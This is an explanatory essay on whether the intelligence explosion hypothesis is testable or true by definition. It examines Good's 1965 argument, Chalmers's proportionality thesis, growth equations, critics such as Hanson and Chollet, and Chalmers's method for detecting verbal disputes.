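# Is the intelligence explosion a testable hypothesis or a matter of definition?

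## What an intelligence explosion is said to be

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would begin once machines can do the work of improving machines. Each better machine would also be better at that work, so machines would surpass humans and keep improving. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for this loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. The statistician I. J. Good named the explosion in 1965. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since argued over whether it will happen and what sort of claim it is. Some think it follows from the meaning of the words, while others treat it as a prediction about the world but disagree about whether anyone could test it and how good the evidence is.

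### Good's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, reports that Good had already described the mechanism in 1959. The passage that later writers quote comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It takes up a few lines of a long paper, most of which concerns the brain and how groups of neurons might carry meaning. Good thought engineers would need a theory of this to design the machine.

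Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good writes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. People who quote the passage often omit this condition.

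Good does not say in these lines what the "even better" machines are better than. The philosopher David Chalmers fills in the steps in *The Singularity* (2010, reprinted 2016). A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that humans can design. Humans designed this first machine, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and if every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows. Later critics have focused on Good's word "unquestionably", since intelligence can keep increasing along such a sequence without increasing quickly. Chalmers distinguishes this argument from a "speed explosion", in which machines run faster and faster, though people sometimes combine the two.

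Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations. Nobody did, but that does not refute his conditional claim that such a machine would set off an explosion if anyone built one. The dispute has mostly been about this conditional claim.

### How "singularity" came to mean several things

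The word "singularity" has a separate origin. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to von Neumann to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which people's familiar way of life would have to end. The remark was about technology and ways of life in general and did not mention intelligent machines. A 1993 essay by the writer Vernor Vinge and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the word, and people began to use it for Good's idea as well.

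By the time Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, surveyed the literature, he could list nine senses.

| Sense | What "singularity" means in it |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
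| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces an intelligence greater than the human one |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from what we know now |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for instance when artificial minds succeed humanity |
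| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings higher payoffs and more instability, until a crisis changes the dynamics |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops speeding up and starts to slow |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity in a finite time |

Some of these are close to opposites. In the inflexion-point reading, the singularity is the moment when growth begins to slow, while in the infinite-progress reading growth has no limit, which Sandberg notes few people, if any, find plausible. Sandberg finds three major groupings: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist whom Sandberg places with Good, treats these as logically distinct schools. He argues that their modest claims support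 one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who dates mid-century events by extending a smooth curve assumes a predictability that a strict prediction horizon would rule out. Yudkowsky's strong version of the intelligence explosion compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

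This confusion has led some critics to want to drop the word "singularity". It has led others to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite, which lets them dismiss the whole idea as physically impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord traces the futurists' word to the mathematical term, but Eden, Moor and colleagues, in the 2012 essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, think black holes inspired the metaphor more than mathematics did. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use the term much, according to AISafety.info in *What are the differences between a singularity…*.

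### A quantity, its acceleration and a break in history

Eden and colleagues found that the various accounts share two features, acceleration and discontinuity. They proposed that together these are necessary and sufficient for a text to count as being about a singularity hypothesis. Thorstad (2024) follows them in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, but lists the quantity that accelerates separately. His version has three components: a quantity, the claim that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

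The quantity varies widely between authors. Kurzweil counts the computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. Others have used economic output, and in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed the amount of coal that society burns, with formulas that put the singularity at about 2025. Good uses intelligence, as does Thorstad, who considers only the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves and sets aside weaker claims about economic growth. The rest of the debate covered here concerns this version, so "singularity hypothesis" will mean the claim that machine intelligence will grow so fast that it causes a break in human history.

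Thorstad collects some answers to how large the discontinuity must be. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, later added such a superintelligence to the definition, alongside acceleration and discontinuity. The 2012 version had left it out only because it was thought to be implied. It is possible to accept some of these conditions and reject others. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier appearances of complex systems.

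In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson give a less demanding version of the hypothesis, in which a period of rapid technological progress follows once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Their wording doesn't mention a thousandfold gain in intelligence or a comparison with a mouse.

### The forms of growth

"Accelerating" is a loose word, and the argument needs a tighter one. Writers on growth commonly use a single equation:

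dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of capability and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the pace. The exponent r, the returns parameter, determines how strongly growth depends on the current level. Sandberg discusses the same equation with different symbols, and Ord explains that economists include the exponent to allow for increasing or decreasing returns.

Suppose A doubles. The speed of improvement is then 2^r times what it was, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement. If r equals 1, these two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is above 1, each takes less time.

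The table shows the results for a capability, A, that starts at 1, with k set at 0.1 and time in years. In every row, A initially rises at a rate of a tenth of its starting level per year.

| r | Form of growth | A after 10 years | A after 19 years | Length of the first three doublings (years) | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2.0 | 2.9 | 10, 20, 40 | 9,990 years |
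| 0.5 | Quadratic | 2.25 | 3.8 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | 612 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.7 | 6.7 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 69 years |
| 1.5 | Hyperbolic | 4.0 | 400 | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 | 19.4 years |

After ten years the rows still look fairly similar. By year 19 the bottom row is far above the others, and at year 20 its value is infinite. Each doubling in that row takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into exactly twenty years. A smaller r delays this. With r at 1.1 the value becomes infinite in year 100, and with r at 1 it never does.

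Growth with r above 1 is hyperbolic. Singular growth is a broader term for any growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Super-exponential growth is broader still and covers any growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that some super-exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date.

We don't have to take the infinity literally. Thorstad describes a well-known 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, in which continued hyperbolic growth would have made the world's population infinite by 2026. Population did grow at roughly that rate for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but it then slowed, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The model can still describe the earlier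 decades well, even though it fails at its end point. Sandberg similarly argues that a model may fit the present and the near future quite well and stop applying before it reaches infinity. He is replying to some growth economists, who required that a "plausible" path of knowledge never reach infinity in finite time and never start from zero at a finite date in the past. Values of r above 1 break the first condition and values below 1 break the second, so only exponential growth meets both. I think Sandberg has the stronger argument, since the economists' conditions assume that one equation must hold for all time.

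The equation also leaves out any upper limit on growth. A common model of growth with a limit K is the logistic curve, on which A grows at a rate proportional to A(K − A). Growth is almost exponential while A is far below K. It begins to slow when A reaches half of K, and A then approaches K without passing it. Thorstad therefore stresses that the singularity hypothesis needs fast growth to continue over many orders of magnitude, not just for a while.

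The phrase "growth rate" is also ambiguous. A relative rate is a percentage change, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 4. An absolute rate is the amount added, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 3. Exponential growth accelerates in the absolute sense, because the amounts added keep getting bigger, but not in the relative sense, because the percentage stays constant. Hyperbolic growth accelerates in both senses.

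Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. He thinks this is why most authors have had faster-than-exponential growth in mind. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

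### Four questions

Discussions of the intelligence explosion often confuse four questions: whether the dispute over it is verbal, whether the claim is true by definition, whether it is testable, and whether the evidence supports it. A dispute is verbal if it disappears once the parties agree on what a word means. For example, two people may agree that a capability doubles every two years but disagree about whether its growth is accelerating, because one means absolute growth and the other means relative growth. They expect the same future measurements.

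A claim is true by definition if anyone who understands its words has to accept it. Part of Good's passage is true by definition. Given his definition, and given that design is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine must be better than any human at designing machines. Whether the explosion also follows by definition is a separate question. Even when a claim is a prediction about the world, people can have a verbal dispute about it if they read it differently. Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis is false, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think it deserves serious attention. Before deciding who is right, we have to check how far they are talking about the same hypothesis.

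A claim is testable if something could count against it. Eden and colleagues asked their contributors "What exactly is being claimed?" and whether the conjecture could be refuted or corroborated, and how. They thought scientists could not take up any singularity hypothesis until someone had restated it as a coherent and falsifiable conjecture. Including numbers makes a claim easier to test. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports the definition used in a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that polls machine-learning researchers. Under that definition, AI automates most research and development, and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Such a claim could turn out wrong, given an agreed measure of technological progress.

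A testable claim can still be poorly supported. Good's forecast for the twentieth century was testable, and it was false. Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is poorly supported rather than empty, and he grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He holds that the hypothesis starts with a low probability, because the growth it requires is so unusual, and that its defenders have not produced strong enough evidence to raise it. Many researchers put the odds higher. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that 53 per cent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey thought an intelligence explosion at least 50 per cent likely, though these estimates are only as reliable as the respondents' reasons for them.

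## The view that the conclusion follows from the definition

Good's passage contains no data. He reasons from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine to its even better successors, and each step looks as certain as inferring "unmarried" from "bachelor". His word "unquestionably" also suits a proof better than a forecast. Critics can therefore charge that his definition already contained the conclusion.

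The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes this criticism in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a 2021 essay in *The New Yorker*. The Mac Observer, in *The Singularity: Can Computers Make Themselves Smarter?*, reports that he compares the idea to an ontological argument, which tries to prove from a definition alone that something exists. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, says that Chiang also examines the argument's unstated assumptions. The best-known ontological argument is by the eleventh-century monk Anselm, who defined God as the greatest being that anyone can conceive. He argued that a God who exists in reality is greater than one who exists only in thought, and concluded that God exists in reality. His contemporary Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island.

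The economist Robin Hanson answers Good much as Gaunilo answered Anselm, with a parallel argument. His 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion" replaces "intelligence" with "betterness". In this version, someone with a comprehensive theory of betterness could use it to get better at making things better, and a betterness explosion would follow. Nobody worries about this, and Hanson thinks a comprehensive theory of intelligence is much like one of betterness. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an online collection of objections and replies, quotes his reason: "very general and useful theories are quite rare". Removing an artificial handicap may improve many abilities at once, but Hanson thinks it is otherwise very hard to improve many different abilities together.

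Chalmers heard another variant from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. It defines a "superteacher" as one who surpasses every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and he suspects that the limits of the brain would shrink the gains.

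These parodies are good evidence that the form of Good's argument can't establish his conclusion by itself, since the same form with other words gives conclusions that few people would accept, but they don't show that his conclusion is false. "Betterness" has no single cause, and what improves a bridge doesn't improve a soup. Intelligence may be different, because many researchers think that one general factor lies behind many human mental abilities, though others deny it and nobody knows whether it would carry over to machines. Hanson's target is also narrower than Good's claim. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with tiny resources and find a big innovation in software. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that an explosion doesn't depend on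 one breakthrough that improves everything, because an AI could improve itself in dozens or thousands of separate ways.

Chiang's comparison with Anselm is also only partly fair. Anselm concluded from a definition that God exists, whereas Good claims only what would follow if an ultraintelligent machine existed. The comparison fits best where Good moves from "better at designing machines" to "could design even better machines", because there he does seem to derive the existence of the machine's successors from its definition.

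### Good's argument in numbered premises

Writing out the unstated steps makes it possible to separate the definitions from the facts.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. (Definition)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Definition)
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore far better than any human at designing machines. (Follows from 1 and 2)
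4. Such a machine can exist, and someone will build it. (Fact)
5. A better designer can produce a more intelligent machine, so each machine can produce one more intelligent than itself. (Fact)
6. The gains stay large enough to add up to a great rise in intelligence. (Fact)
7. Each cycle of design and construction is short enough to make the rise rapid. (Fact)
8. Machines therefore soon leave human intelligence far behind. (Follows from 3 to 7)

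The critics are right about the first three lines, and Good's conditional claim does not depend on premise 4. The remaining premises are claims about how design works.

Premise 5 is the easiest to mistake for a definition, because it seems obvious that a better designer designs better things. But being better at an activity doesn't always lead to a better result. A perfect noughts and crosses player beats a child but can only draw against another perfect player. Similarly, if human designers could already reach the limit, a better designer might work faster or waste less money but still arrive at the same best design.

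A defender could define "more intelligent" more strictly as "better at every intellectual activity, including design". Any more intelligent machine would then be a better designer by definition. But the defender would still have to show, as a matter of fact, that each machine can outperform its maker at everything at once, because a machine that designed better than its maker but reasoned worse about law would no longer count as more intelligent.

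### Large gains and short cycles

Suppose that human intelligence has the value 1 on some scale and that the first machine reaches 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent. Chalmers considers a case in which this machine's successor gains only 5 per cent, the next gains 2.5 per cent, and so on. The successive values are 1.100, 1.155, 1.184 and 1.199. After ten generations the value is 1.213, and it never passes about 1.21. Every machine builds a better one forever, as premise 5 requires, but nothing like an explosion occurs. Shorter cycles would only bring the machines to the same limit sooner.

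If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a thousandfold rise takes 73 generations. That is about six years if a generation takes a month, or 730 years if it takes a decade. The generation time may also change, perhaps because later designs are harder to find or because better machines work faster.

| Length of each generation, if the first takes a year | Time for 73 generations | Form of growth |
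|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10 per cent longer than the one before | About 10,500 years | Linear |
| Every generation takes a year | 73 years | Exponential |
| Each takes about 9 per cent less time than the one before | Just under 11 years | Hyperbolic |

The gain per generation is the same in every row. Showing that each machine can improve on the last by a constant percentage therefore does not establish that growth over time is exponential, let alone faster.

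Chalmers gives an even quicker case, which combines the intelligence explosion with a speed explosion. Each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. By an outside clock, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop the process short of infinity. The rapid growth in this example comes almost entirely from the assumption about speed, which is not part of Good's definition.

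### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper partly to make opponents say which premise they reject. He defines AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each later step.

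Chalmers bases his case for the arrival of AI on the prospect of emulating a brain and on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ rests on the idea of an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. By this definition, an extendible method leads beyond the human level. Whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible is a factual question, and Chalmers gives examples of methods that may not be. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children, and emulating a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent. He expects programming, machine learning or artificial evolution to be extendible.

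The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's argument. Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. By definition, each later machine in the series is created by the one before it and exceeds its intelligence by at least δ. He labels several claims as definitional, including that AI₁ exists if any AI+ does. He labels as substantive the claim that a machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can create a system significantly more intelligent than any that its creator can create.

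This claim depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. He thus concedes to Good's critics that much of the argument follows from definitions, but he identifies a premise that could be false. The thesis would fail if intelligence had an upper limit, if the gains shrank as in the example above, or if greater intelligence did not bring greater design ability.

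He also requires the thesis to hold only for one class of machines over a modest number of steps, not for all possible machines or without end. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence and δ is a ratio of 1.1, 49 generations are enough. If δ is instead a fixed increase of a tenth of the human level, the same rise takes 990 generations.

He argues for the thesis only briefly. He thinks a 10 per cent increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably bring breakthroughs, which would make the next gain much larger than 10 per cent. He also says that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example contrasts Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence because it compares two points within the human range without measuring the gap in ability or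 in results, and because Turing did not design anything more intelligent than himself. Thorstad also finds the evidence for such growth insufficient.

Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He notes that if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be nearly trivial. His own definition is narrower, though he admits that it doesn't clearly settle whether scarce resources count. If improvement stalled for lack of energy, a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep the thesis, while a critic could answer that the machines never had the capacity. Chalmers says the choice matters little for his purposes, but it matters a good deal for testing the thesis, since energy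 and money are always limited.

### The argument without a definition of intelligence

If the word "intelligence" causes the trouble, we can drop it. Chalmers tries this with two capacities, G and H. G might be programming ability, and H some reasoning ability that people care about. He calls G self-amplifying if we can create a system with more G than we have and, from there on, any system with more G than another is also better at creating systems with G, by at least the same proportion.

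Suppose that humans score 100 on G and can build a machine that scores 110. Because its score is 1.1 times ours, the best system it can build must score at least 1.1 times the best that we can build, or 121. That system can in turn build one that scores at least 133. G rises without limit unless a defeater intervenes, and H rises with it provided that a large enough increase in G can produce any given value of H. Chalmers points out that the process need not run forever. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, 73 generations at 10 per cent each are again enough.

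This version resolves part of Hanson's objection. G can be a single skill, so nobody has to find a theory that improves every ability together. But the argument now needs a new factual premise, that other abilities improve along with G. A machine might become an extraordinary programmer without getting better at science or at making peace. Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations an open question. He thinks a weaker link may be enough, since a machine that is brilliant at design could create other systems with abilities it lacks. In his example, design ability may help a machine create happy systems even if it doesn't make the machine itself happy.

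Once G counts as self-amplifying, the explosion in G follows by logic, much as "better at designing" followed from Good's definition. But Chalmers doesn't treat his definition as proof that anything satisfies it. People could investigate whether programming ability does. The formal version also doesn't specify how fast G would rise. Chalmers supports the claim that the rise would be fast with a separate premise, that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

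### McDermott's objection

In a 2012 response to Chalmers, the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit", as in the series whose limit is near 1.21.

Chalmers answers that McDermott has overlooked the definitions, which require every machine in the series to exceed its creator by at least δ. Gains that shrink towards nothing are therefore not a counterexample. In the example, the 5 per cent machine falls short of δ, so it doesn't qualify as AI₂.

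The answer is logically correct, but it leaves the argument dependent on the premise that each machine will have a successor. If gains shrink, AI₁ exists but AI₂ does not, so that premise is false and the argument is valid but unsound. Chalmers accepts that one can question the premise, but says McDermott's formal point gives no reason to reject it. McDermott also objects that no method of improvement is extendible without limit. Chalmers replies that he uses extendible methods only for the small step from AI to AI+, and that he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

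Chalmers has a fallback in case machines do run into a limit on intelligence. A being might still achieve in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he would place it as far above us as we are above a dog, if not a mouse. But in 2010 he had stipulated that a gain in speed alone is not a gain in intelligence. Part of the dispute here is therefore verbal, since two people could agree on everything such a being would do and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had produced it. Chalmers grants the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's point that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and he is willing to stipulate which improvements count.

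A definition cannot settle whether gains in design ability persist. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky makes this the central issue. He calls it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind one gets by putting the work of existing minds into making new ones. Chalmers thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and he regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on it.

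A 2018 blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, offers some evidence on returns. Over more than thirty years, the computing power available for chess programs grew exponentially, and the algorithms improved at a similar pace. Yet the programs' Elo ratings, which measure playing strength by the chance of beating an opponent, rose in almost a straight line. If machine design works the same way, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence after a time T grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. This evidence covers only one activity measured on one scale, so it doesn't refute the proportionality thesis. The post's author finds similar diminishing returns in machine design very plausible but not certain, and considers this a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more one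 can achieve with more computing resources.

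## Redefinitions that answer the question by themselves

Whether gains in design ability persist is a question of fact, but a writer can make it look settled without examining any machine by redefining "intelligence explosion". If the term includes any process in which knowledge helps produce more knowledge, an intelligence explosion has been under way for centuries, and if it includes only growth that reaches infinity, there will never be one.

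### Explosions that have already happened

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and Goertzel mention the broad usage in an aside, remarking that the explosion they have in mind is arguably part of a much larger one that began long ago. They accept this as a meaningful use of the term but don't adopt it. Following Good, they reserve "intelligence explosion" for the phase that begins when a sufficiently able machine starts working at an AI research laboratory.

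They are less strict about speed, and would still call a climb from the human level to 1,000 times that level "an explosion of sorts" if it took a century. That is growth of about 7 per cent a year, a rate some national economies have kept up for decades. They also build part of their conclusion into the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. They count a machine as a proper AGI only if it can compete with the best human minds, and infer that the first AGI could start an explosion. They admit that a machine with just enough general ability to run a household might be no use in a laboratory, but their definition excludes it. The definition is misleading only if someone forgets it and expects an explosion as soon as a machine reaches the average human level.

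In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) writes, "The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'", and he considers it over by the end of 1918. He finds everything people expect from a singularity in the nineteenth century, including exponential but unpredictable growth of technology, a disorienting change in human life, a fusion of people with machines, and vast inhuman systems for processing information, which he identifies as markets and bureaucracies. The economic historian Brad DeLong takes up the idea but starts the transformation in 1750 and divides it into two stages, the second of which runs to 2010.

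Shalizi's idea, which he calls a "semi-crank pet notion", is partly a joke, but it exposes a weakness in some definitions. The Industrial Revolution satisfies both conditions in the 2012 definition by Eden and colleagues, acceleration and discontinuity. Only the superintelligence condition, which Eden added later, excludes it. Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the way people are, so nothing on his list is a machine that outthinks its designers. Vinge (2010) treats creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension" as central, and he expects their arrival to differ in kind from the Industrial Revolution.

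"Superintelligence" can be just as easy to achieve. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that a pocket calculator qualifies if the word means exceeding human intelligence at something. So does a dog that sniffs out drugs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed this problem and required a superintelligence to greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". His definition excludes the calculator and the dog. It leaves open how many domains are enough, so people could still disagree about a system that beats every mathematician and programmer but can't run a business.

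Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", that the takeoff had started. He called scientists' use of AI to speed up AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he granted that this is not the same as a system updating its own code without help. He also described progress as one smooth exponential curve that always looks steep ahead and flat behind.

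Altman is right about the shape of an exponential. If something doubles every year, then in any year it is about a thousand times what it was ten years earlier and a thousandth of what it will be ten years later. Because this holds for every year, the curve has no special point at which a takeoff could start. A singularity that consists of steady exponential growth therefore involves acceleration but no break in history. Altman does make testable claims, such as his forecast that systems able to find novel insights would probably arrive in 2026. He also says that if AI let researchers do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be different. Such a speedup would be an explosion in a much stronger sense than his title suggests.

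### Explosions that could never happen

The simplest way to rule out an intelligence explosion by definition is to require infinite growth, which no physical machine can achieve. Almost no proponent predicts infinite growth, and the mathematician Olle Häggström has complained about critics who read the hypothesis this way. Loosemore and Goertzel point out that Good made no claim of limitless improvement. Even Kurzweil, whose forecasts are among the boldest, predicts a finite increase, a billionfold by 2045.

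Showing that capability cannot become infinite rules out very little else. In the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, with r at 1.5, capability is already a million times its starting level one week before it would become infinite. Physical limits may well stop the growth much sooner, but a critic would have to show where.

Another way to get a "no" is to move the threshold whenever a machine reaches it. People once treated playing chess well as a sign of intelligence, but stopped when computers could do it. AI Myths quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler's summary of this habit: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Taken literally as a definition, this means no machine ever becomes intelligent, so an explosion of machine intelligence is impossible no matter what machines do.

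The AI researcher François Chollet comes close to ruling out an intelligence explosion by definition in his 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". In the passages that AI Myths reproduces, he argues that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. An octopus is good at being an octopus, but a human brain in an octopus's body would probably fail. Under this definition, no general intelligence exists that could explode. But the version of Chalmers's argument that uses a single capacity, G, escapes this objection, because designing AI systems is itself a specific problem. Chollet also offers evidence that doesn't depend on his definition. He says that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional control over their surroundings, which suggests that circumstances limit what intelligence can achieve.

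### The loop that is already running

Scientists use discoveries to build instruments, software and mathematical tools, which help them make more discoveries. Science is therefore a self-improving system, and Chollet's essay argues that it has not exploded. In his judgement, physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the number of researchers was doubling every 15 to 20 years, which is roughly a six- to tenfold increase over half a century. He thinks progress did not speed up because discoveries became harder to make, more researchers were harder to coordinate, and each one needed longer training. He concludes that a machine with a better brain would join this long-running loop without changing its character.

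The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Chollet on his blog. He agrees that intelligence alone doesn't explain why some people have changed history, and he finds it unhelpful to think of computers as a new species. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use it to make more progress. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, and physicists use computers to run simulations. He expects the acceleration to continue through better tools rather than through simulated geniuses.

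Chollet and Shalizi both widen the idea of an intelligence explosion and look for one in the history of science and industry. Shalizi finds exponential growth there and says that the singularity has already happened, while Chollet finds roughly steady progress and says that self-improvement doesn't lead to explosions. Widening the definition therefore doesn't determine the answer until someone also chooses what to measure.

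The software engineer Ramez Naam made a similar argument about companies in 2010, which Vinding quotes in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* Naam gives the example of Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which make the next round of design easier. He counts such groups of people and computers as self-improving superhuman intelligences. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger, as did Google's growth in revenue, staff and servers. Vinding adds that even these companies depend on the rest of the world economy, so the question of whether intelligence can explode is basically the question of whether the economy can.

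These examples are good evidence against the claim that any self-improving loop must explode, but weaker evidence about a loop in which machines do nearly all the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools. They think automated AI research may differ in how much the AI systems contribute to producing the next generation. As AI systems take over more of the research, each improvement in them speeds up a larger share of it.

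To see why the share matters, suppose that tools do part of a project and people do the rest, one after the other, and that only the tools get faster.

| Share of the project's time that the tools take at first | Speed-up of the project if the tools become ten times faster | Greatest possible speed-up, however fast the tools become |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 50 per cent | 1.8 times | 2 times |
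| 90 per cent | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100 per cent | 10 times | No limit |

A company in the top row can improve its tools for decades without any explosion, so Intel's history is weak evidence about the bottom rows. AI research may never reach those rows, though. Vinding expects that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become the obstacles. In the table, these belong to the part of the work that doesn't speed up. How large this part will be is a factual question, and we can't answer it by calling both processes "self-improvement".

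### Chalmers's method for detecting a verbal dispute

Chalmers's "Verbal Disputes" (2011) proposes a general method for separating such questions from quarrels about words. Chalmers takes an example from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on whether "go round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, or being in front of it, then at its side and behind it. He goes round it only in the first sense, because the squirrel always faces him. People who argue about this agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment.

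The parties stop using the disputed term and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the world. If they can't, it was wholly verbal, except in rare cases where they lack more basic words in which to state a real disagreement. They can also split the term in two, with a subscript for each party's meaning, and check whether they still disagree about either.

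Most of the apparent conflict between Shalizi and Vinge disappears if the word "singularity" is banned. Shalizi's claim becomes that technology transformed human life during the long nineteenth century, which Vinge has no reason to deny. Vinge's claim becomes that people will probably create, or become, creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual respect, and Shalizi doesn't say that this has already happened. They may still disagree over Shalizi's remark that science fiction sets a "pale mirage" of the singularity in the future. If he means that superhuman machines would change life less than industrialization did, Vinge would reject that, and we could eventually find out who was right.

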